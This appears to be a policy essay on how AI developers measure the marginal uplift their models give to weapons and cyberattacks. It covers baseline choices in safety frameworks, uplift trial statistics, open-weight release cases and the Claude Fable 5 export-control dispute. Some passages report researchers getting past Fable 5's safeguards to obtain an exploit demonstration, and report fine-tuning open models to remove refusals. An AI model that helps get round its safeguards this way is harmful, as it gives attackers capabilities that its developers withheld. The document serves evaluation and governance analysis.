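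OpenAI was still using these thresholds in the late summer of 2026. In August, it treated new versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna models as High in the biological and chemical domain. Any help that rival models were giving by then could not lower that rating, because the baseline was 2021. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework but gave no new wording for the thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing cybersecurity threshold to the company's next model.

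A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses two baselines in the same scale. The company wrote it to meet Californian and European rules, and it sorts models into tiers. In Tier 1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model gives minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, or minor help to experts. In Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. As public information and search engines improve, a model could fit both descriptions, with little advantage over a search engine of 2026 but a large one over the tools of 2021. A cautious reader would apply the higher tier, but the descriptions do not specify which one applies.

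Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later date, but only for one of its two weapons thresholds. Under version 3.4, in effect from July 2026, a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so the date illustrates the baseline but is not a fixed rule.

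The threshold for known weapons applies sooner, because it concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" those people, and no footnote specifies what the help is relative to. The 2023 baseline might apply to both thresholds, but Anthropic attached it only to the other one.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also uses a historical baseline, but one that does not depend on a calendar year. One of the two ways to reach the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration. Since the comparison is with progress that people made largely by themselves, the baseline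 should not rise as AI does more of the work.

In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, a model reaches the first weapons threshold if its help to attackers with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm at a severe scale. METR describes the comparison as a "baseline without generative AI". Such a baseline isn't tied to a particular year, so it could include improvements in websites and laboratory equipment, but it would never include other chatbots. The policy also allows for weaker security if similar public models are less secure, so DeepMind takes other AI models into account when it decides how to respond to a danger, though not when it identifies one.

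### Thresholds with a moving or missing comparison

Microsoft is the most explicit about using a moving baseline. In its February 2025 policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the company considers a model's marginal uplift over "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". If Microsoft assessed the same model twice, a year apart, the second rating could be lower because of what other companies had published in between.

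Amazon's policy, also from February 2025, is ambiguous about the baseline. The company looks for material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". The only example suggests a baseline without AI, but a downloadable chatbot is also an existing tool in the ordinary sense. Williams and colleagues conclude only that the phrase might include other models. In the invented example, the uplift is 14 points if the baseline excludes AI and 6 if it includes other models.

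OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks has a similar ambiguity. A model reaches the threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI doesn't say which year's bottlenecks count as "existing". If a rival's model had already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer existed for its own model to remove.

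A company can avoid this argument by setting a threshold based on what a model can do, without comparing it to a baseline. OpenAI does this in its higher, "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets one version of that threshold if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level. A second model with the same ability would reach it too, however Astra had changed the baseline.

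Other developers also have thresholds of this kind. METR quotes the coding company Magic, which counts a model as dangerous if a malicious non-expert could use it to make a viable pandemic agent. METR also says xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A model's benchmark score doesn't depend on what other models can do, although someone still has to decide which score indicates danger. These thresholds are closer to measures of absolute risk, so a company that uses them can't excuse its model by citing what other companies' models can do.

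### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta once used the most permissive of these comparisons but has since dropped it. Its *Frontier AI Framework* based thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An appendix, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, set a stricter condition for the highest, "critical" level. A model reached that level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

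Suppose that two companies have each released a model that would let a small group build a certain weapon, and that nothing else would. If someone removed the first model, the group could use the second, so the scenario does not depend on the first model in particular. The same is true of the second. Neither model is critical, although the group could not have built the weapon in a world without both. Two equally dangerous models would each pass the test because the other existed. (Courts and philosophers have long dealt with harms that have several sufficient causes.)

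The test would have flagged the first such model if nobody had released another, but once that model was out, it would never have flagged a second. Read literally, it would even have let the first company remove its safeguards after the second model was released.

Meta's wording was also permissive in requiring the model to be necessary for the harm. A model that raised a group's chance of success from 5% to 60% might not have been critical under this test, because the scenario could have occurred without it. For the same reason, the invented model could pass against every baseline in the table, including the one where novices have no tools, since 1% of them succeed anyway. Under Microsoft's policy, a model that is much more helpful than every open-weight model gives a large uplift even if the harm could have occurred without it.

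Meta may not have applied the test so literally. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applied the definition in practice, and Meta defined its lower thresholds, "high" and "moderate", by the amount of uplift.

A baseline with a fixed date would have solved the problem of the two models. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, and its "net new" criterion also depends on whether the harm could happen without the technology. But OpenAI's baseline, the tools of 2021, excludes all frontier AI, while Meta's excluded only one model. In the case of the two models, people could not have built the weapon with the tools of 2021, so the danger is net new however many models can help with it.

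Meta replaced the test in April 2026. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the policy. Under the new policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. This is an improvement because a model can contribute substantially to a scenario even if another model does too.

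The general definition does not specify what a model's contribution is measured against. For each new model, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, drawn from its own and other companies', and promises to publish their test results alongside the new model's. It uses the class to track the new model's performance and to anticipate risks, neither of which requires subtracting the risk that other models already pose. But Meta also considers evaluations of other relevant models when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. An assessor could treat a dangerous rival model as a warning about what the new one might do, or as a reason to think that the new one contributes less.

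## Measuring how much a model adds

After specifying a baseline, a developer has to measure how much the model adds to it. The most direct way is an uplift trial, which works much like a drug trial.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people of a set skill level, such as undergraduates who have never worked in a laboratory. They randomly assign each person to a group that uses the model or a control group that works without it, so that only chance decides which group gets the more talented people. Both groups do the same harmless proxy task, and graders score the work without knowing who had the model. If the assisted group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

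The uplift measured for the same model can vary with the study's design, including who takes part. Novices have more to learn from a model, but experts ask it better questions and catch its mistakes. The evidence on who gains more is mixed. Several specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic in early 2026 concluded that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one warned that people may just fail to notice errors outside their own field. For chemistry tasks with a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that users with more expertise got more out of it.

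A trial's time limit also affects how much uplift it measures. A model that only makes people faster will raise the success rate in a two-day trial, because more of the assisted group will finish in time. In a two-month trial, the control group may catch up.

Organisers also have to decide which version of the model to use. If participants get the public version, its refusals will limit what they can do, and the trial will measure the model and its safeguards together. That is reasonable for a hosted product but misleading for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards. The control group's tools also matter because they set the baseline. But judging by the results so far, the most important choice may be whether the task is written or practical.

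### The 2024 trials

In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, published a trial in which twelve teams of three planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The graders' scores showed no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other did slightly better. The models sometimes refused to help, so the trial was partly a test of their safeguards. With about four teams in each condition, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

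OpenAI published a larger trial of GPT-4 the same month, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. The biologists used a research version of the model that refused less. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These trials tested models far weaker than those of 2026, so a developer can't use them to argue that a current model adds little to existing risk.

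### Trials on paper

By 2025, the results of written trials had become less reassuring. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

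*Dual-Use Risk*, an online guide, gives the result as a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The company did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous, but in a safety case, no longer being able to show that a model is safe is enough to require action.

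Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more demanding written task. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten also had the previous model (Claude Opus 4.6), and twelve had the new one.

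Protocols written with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The new model's users did significantly better than the internet-only control group, but nobody wrote a complete protocol. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had been below 1.8, a fixed threshold that did not depend on how the control group performed.

Groups this small also produce odd results. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the people who later used its successor. Anthropic notes that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The extra day might explain the difference, or it might be due to chance.

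The model also completed the task five times without a human participant, averaging 4.0 failures, about as few as the people it had helped. When a model does this well alone, researchers may learn little about its users from a written trial that they couldn't learn from a cheaper automated test.

The clearest evidence of uplift on computer-based tasks comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices with and without language models on several biology benchmarks. It describes the assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly 3.4-fold. The effect is still big, but it varied by task. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, while on a long written virology task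 the assisted group scored slightly lower than the control group.

### Trials in the laboratory

The largest trial to put novices in a real laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks. Together, these resemble part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals and equipment but no instructions. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

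The trial was unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, participants handed in samples under code numbers, and couriers mixed the two groups' samples before anyone graded them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

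Most of the other results favoured the AI group. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked.

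Because so few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI raises success at a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic cited a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models in its August 2026 risk report. The estimate is a fair summary of the trial, but Hong and colleagues did this analysis after the fact, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

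The result was weak partly because of how people used the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the cloning task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that novices would find hard to spot.

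One of the trial's organisers suggests, in an account published by METR (2026), that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because people may take a long time to learn to use a model well and other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of it. A determined attacker would have that time. The organiser still concludes that the risk from AI in biology was lower in mid-2025 than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, and the trial supports that conclusion.

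Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a smaller laboratory study that found no uplift, but in which everyone, including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well. If the control group nearly always succeeds, the model has little room to improve on it. If almost everyone fails, as on the core tasks in the larger trial, a moderate improvement is hard to see. A proxy task is informative only if its difficulty is somewhere in between, and the organisers have to guess the right difficulty before they start.

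Many people attribute the gap between written and practical results to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this idea, and they cite the Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses. The cell culture result partly supports them, since more than half of the control group learned a task that experts had expected to require a mentor. But very few people in either group completed the core tasks, so practical difficulty does protect against some novices. It is still unknown how well it protects against a patient and well-funded group.

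### What a null result leaves open

A trial that finds no significant uplift has not shown that there is none. Suppose that 100 people use the model and 100 don't, and that 15% of the first group succeed against 10% of the second. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.047

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −4 to +14 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the organisers would report no significant effect. But it also includes an increase from 10% to 24%, which is more than a doubling.

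Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It was a superiority trial, which could show that AI helps but was not designed to show that it doesn't.

A developer making a marginal-uplift argument needs something closer to an equivalence test. It first states the largest increase it would accept, then has to show that the whole plausible range for the true increase lies below that limit. Only the upper end of the range matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective isn't a safety concern. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test. It rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a small or sloppy trial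 gives a wide range and fails.

Such a test needs many participants. With the numbers below, it has a 5% chance of passing a model whose true uplift is exactly at the limit and an 80% chance of passing the model described in each row.

| True success rate without the model | True success rate with it | Largest acceptable increase | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 points | about 450 |
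| 10% | 12% | 5 points | about 1,340 |
| 10% | 10% | 2 points | about 2,780 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 points | about 4,900 |

Even the easiest of these tests needs almost six times as many people as the largest laboratory trial so far. Developers can reduce the number by grading work on a scale instead of as pass or fail, because a score gives more information about each person. But then someone has to decide how large an increase in score would mean that an attack is meaningfully more likely, and nobody has a good way to do that.

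The limit on uplift also has to be in the right units. The laboratory trial can't rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success on the core tasks. The result is more informative in percentage points, because few people in either group succeeded. A standard calculation puts the upper end of the 95% interval at an increase of about 7 points. For the mid-2025 models, a developer could cite this result to show it had kept a promise to stay below 15 points, but not a promise to stay below 5.

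This distinction matters more here than in medicine because of developers' incentives. A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, so it loses money if the trial is too small. An AI developer making a marginal-uplift argument wants to find no effect, and it can get that result by recruiting few people, giving them little time and not teaching them how to use the model. I know of no evidence that any developer has done this on purpose, but a finding of "no significant uplift" from a small trial still provides close to no information.

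Good trials are also slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. They can do this for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, so open-weight developers, who rely most on the argument that marginal risk is low, would need their evidence before release.

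For weapons that already exist, Anthropic no longer relies on showing that uplift is small. In September 2026, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people who have basic technical training. It treated the model as if it could and applied the corresponding safeguards. This is a sensible approach when nobody can measure uplift precisely, but only developers willing to have safeguards can take it.

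### Who belongs in the control group

Keeping AI away from a control group is already difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on the devices and the network, and let participants do research only during supervised hours. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions, but heavier use would have. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 20% succeed with it. If a third of the control group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to about 13% and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to less than 7, which makes the model look safer than it is.

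Once everyone uses AI, a control group with no AI access could exaggerate the uplift, because people who normally work with a chatbot may be out of practice at working without one. No real attacker would work under that restriction either. But if the control group can use last year's model, the trial measures only how much the new model adds to that one, and leaves out everything earlier models added.

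Organisers can get both numbers by running three groups, as Anthropic did in its protocol trial: one with no AI, one with an older model and one with the new model. The trial's weak point was the group with no AI, which had only six people. An old open-weight model would make a good permanent comparison because researchers can keep a copy and reuse it every year, whereas companies eventually retire hosted models.

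Some recent exercises replace the control group with an estimate. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Anthropic could claim a speed-up of about 36 times based on their average of 72.5 eight-hour days, but the exercise did not measure how long the work takes without AI.

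The exercise did compare specialists in plant disease with general biologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' missing expertise. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. With only five or six teams in each exercise, either result could be luck. Seven of nine participants in the second exercise rated the task impossible without the model, but people can misjudge what they could have done without a tool they have just used.

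In another trial for Claude Mythos Preview, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and graders judged the results consistent with those from earlier models. Anthropic describes no control group. Without one, a trial can show whether the plans would work, but not how much the model contributed to them.

### From uplift to risk

Even a perfect trial measures only skill, so a developer still has to estimate attempts and damage to get from uplift to marginal risk.

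A model's effect also depends on how many steps an attack has. If an attack had five independent steps and a model made success at each one 1.42 times as likely, the whole attack would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. The laboratory trial suggests that gains on real tasks don't multiply this simply. Multiplying the task-level figure across the three core tasks would predict almost a threefold increase, but Hong and colleagues' estimate for the three together was only 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

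For cyberattacks, developers can also learn from real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) examines cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assesses how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. These cases involve real criminals and targets, which no trial can offer. But there is no control group, so Anthropic has to judge what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The cases also include only the misuse that Anthropic noticed.

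The most systematic attempt to estimate harm from capability is a pair of papers published in December 2025 by the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine types of cyberattack. The researchers first estimate the yearly damage from each type of attack with little or no use of AI. They then ask how a model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change each factor in that estimate, from the number of attackers to the damage per attack. Experts give ranges for these factors, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges and combines them into a range for the total yearly damage.

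In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their results support that advice. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models acting as experts gave them for the others. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The models' probabilities were similar to the humans', but their estimates of the quantities were often much lower, and their answers showed less uncertainty. The total risk depends as much on those quantities as on the chance of success, but a trial can measure only the chance of success.

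Predicting human performance from benchmark scores also relies mostly on opinion, and the laboratory trial is a rare check on such opinions. Before the results came out, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the large uplift they predicted did not appear. Cybersecurity experts may do better, because they see attacks all the time and can compare a forecast with the next year's losses. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and there is no rise, its designers will know the model is flawed.

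Biological weapons provide almost no such feedback. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions researchers who have estimated how much likelier an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. A good trial could test the 10% figure, but it could not measure how many of those undergraduates would want to cause an epidemic, and the estimate depends heavily on that number.

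Companies can avoid false precision by giving their conclusions in words. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company's August report gives numbers for novel weapons. According to thezvi, these include a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the three high estimates gives a result 400 times larger than multiplying the three low ones. Uplift from a model would mainly change the chance that an attempt succeeds, and thezvi reasonably asks whether that estimate shouldn't depend on how much the AI helps.

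He also objects to using a figure like 1.42 to measure danger at all. AI speeds up almost all intellectual work, so a modest multiplier doesn't worry him much. He worries more about a tenfold acceleration, or about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do before. A ratio is a poor measure of that last case. If nobody in the control group succeeds and three people in the assisted group do, the ratio is infinite, but the useful result is that three people can now do something they couldn't before.

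## Comparing a new model with open models already released

Comparing one model with another is faster and cheaper than running an uplift trial, which is slow and expensive. A developer can download the best open-weight models, run them on the same tests as its own model, and argue that the new model adds little because the scores are close. This comparison matters most when the developer is about to publish the new model's weights, because the developer can't rely on safeguards after that.

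### Why open models suit the argument

The counterfactual-availability argument is strongest when an open-weight model already offers the same help, because nobody can withdraw that model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such models as having "no undo button". Anyone can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely, and users can bypass the safeguards or train them away at little cost. Licences don't do much to prevent misuse either. The paper mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

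Removing an open model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person or team has to do it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who rely on published tools to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. If a professional team strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. So once one open model gives attackers a certain kind of help, a second model that gives the same help to the same people probably adds little risk.

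### Why a mistake is permanent

A company that keeps a model closed can publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are public. Suppose a developer releases an open model because it scored no higher than existing ones, and six months later somebody finds a way to make it much more capable. If the model were hosted, the developer could add a filter or shut it down, but because the weights are public, it can only warn people and hope that others strengthen their defences.

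A developer therefore needs a larger margin of safety for an open release than for a hosted one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. But the availability argument tends to lead developers to accept a smaller margin, because it makes an open release seem to add little risk.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report that judged open-weight models by their marginal risk. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was a reasonable policy for the models of the time. But a later restriction can only stop future releases, so the government would have to act before a dangerous model came out.

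A year later, Özcan and colleagues still found no common standard for when developers should publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. The gap persisted in 2026, when the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covered certain closed models but reportedly no open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

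### OpenAI's case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and published an unusually detailed argument for doing so. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two main questions about the larger model: whether attackers could train it to reach the company's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Only the second question is about marginal risk, because its answer depends on what other open models can already do.

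Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who ran the tests, explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI gave comparison with other open models more weight than in earlier releases because it could not intervene after publishing the weights. The connection isn't obvious, because being unable to intervene is a reason for more caution, whereas such a comparison usually makes a model look safer. The most charitable reading is that any change an open release makes to what people can do is permanent, so the developer should find out whether it makes one.

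Wallace and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because testing only the released version would have missed what attackers could turn it into. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The comparison included three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold.

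In biology, the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of hands-on knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in published laboratory protocols. On long written questions, the open models' scores differed by no more than noise, but on a new test of troubleshooting unpublished protocols, the modified model did significantly better than the three other open models. It scored one point above o3 on the hands-on test and below o3 on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran further tests, found the modified model about level with o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek.

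For cyberattacks, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, and no version of gpt-oss did better. Extra training helped little, mostly because the model failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools. The version with extra training came within three points of o3 on the hardest hacking puzzles, but no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's case on cyber risk was therefore mainly an inability argument, and it would have been about as strong if no other open model had existed.

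The comparison with open models was one of several factors in OpenAI's decision to release the model. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues say their results "contributed to" the decision. They also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels through small increases. OpenAI did not argue that the availability of other models would have excused releasing a High-capability one. The marginal-risk argument is most defensible when it adds a condition to an absolute limit instead of replacing that limit.

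### Weak points in the gpt-oss case

The baseline changed during OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss. The company mainly considered DeepSeek R1 at first, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other companies released them partway through. According to the model card, those two models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss was no longer a significant step forward. SecureBio had finished its analysis before they came out, and in its tests the modified gpt-oss did better than the best open model SecureBio considered. OpenAI was right to add the newer models, because attackers could download them too. But the case for releasing the same gpt-oss model would have been noticeably weaker a little earlier.

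Another flaw biased the comparison against OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues spent a lot of effort making gpt-oss more dangerous but did not do the same for its competitors, so they probably underestimated what attackers could get from those models. A fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss's lead smaller.

The absolute part of the case is harder to check. METR (2025) reviewed the test methods under a nondisclosure agreement. Its recommendations had to concern better testing and be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR considered five of its six high-urgency recommendations implemented. The exception was its request for clear criteria for reaching the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

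The missing criteria matter because o3 was close to the threshold. It had already beaten expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, but it fell short at finding errors in protocols and on a troubleshooting test that OpenAI added later. So OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was no more capable than o3 depended heavily on one kind of laboratory skill and on a threshold that outsiders could not see.

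METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the imagined one. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. This is plausible, because developers publish open weights partly so that people will improve them.

### Open releases in 2026

Open models became much more capable over the following year, but not all of their developers published a case like OpenAI's. The Next Web describes tests in which the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

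Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, was more open about the risks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. As Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. It then published scores from its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

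| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's without the cuts, but it scored 4.7 points below after them. Moonshot used the comparison to make its model less dangerous, which is better than using it only to defend a finished model. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, so a developer that aims only to stay below the best open model can make a large advance whenever a rival has already made one.

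The cuts may also be easier to reverse than they look. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that models resist harmful retraining much better if developers filter dangerous material out of the initial training data. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model shares a base with Kimi K3 and that most of the differences come from later training. If the base model had already learned from cyberattack material, removing such material from the later stages might offer less protection. Moonshot could test this by trying to restore the lost skills, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

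Maier also points out that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post, not a technical report. It gives a useful comparison on one kind of harm, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights when it published the post, so outsiders could not check the numbers.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made an availability argument about a closed model in June 2026. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave selected security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

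On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the capability in the Amazon report as "widely available from other models" and warns that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reports tests in which several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

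This is better evidence than most availability arguments have, because Anthropic ran the same tasks on named alternatives, at least one of which can't be recalled. It shows that the flaws in the Amazon report were not a sign of unique danger, but not how much more the bypass could have unlocked. A task that every model can do is too easy to show what the strongest one adds, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The risk depended mainly on whether the bypass gave access to those abilities. Anthropic concluded that it did not, because it was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work.

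The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic says the letter imposing the controls gave no specific details of the security concern. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers considered its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public record links the end of the controls to the safeguards, though the government may have found the availability argument persuasive.

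In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) accuses Anthropic of changing its story. He points out that the company presented an earlier Mythos model as a watershed in cybersecurity, then emphasised how ordinary Fable 5's findings were after the government restricted that model. The accusation is only partly fair, since Anthropic could be right both that Mythos has exceptional abilities and that the Amazon researchers had not reached them. But a company shouldn't be the only one to run the comparison if it sometimes benefits from calling its model unique and sometimes from calling it replaceable.

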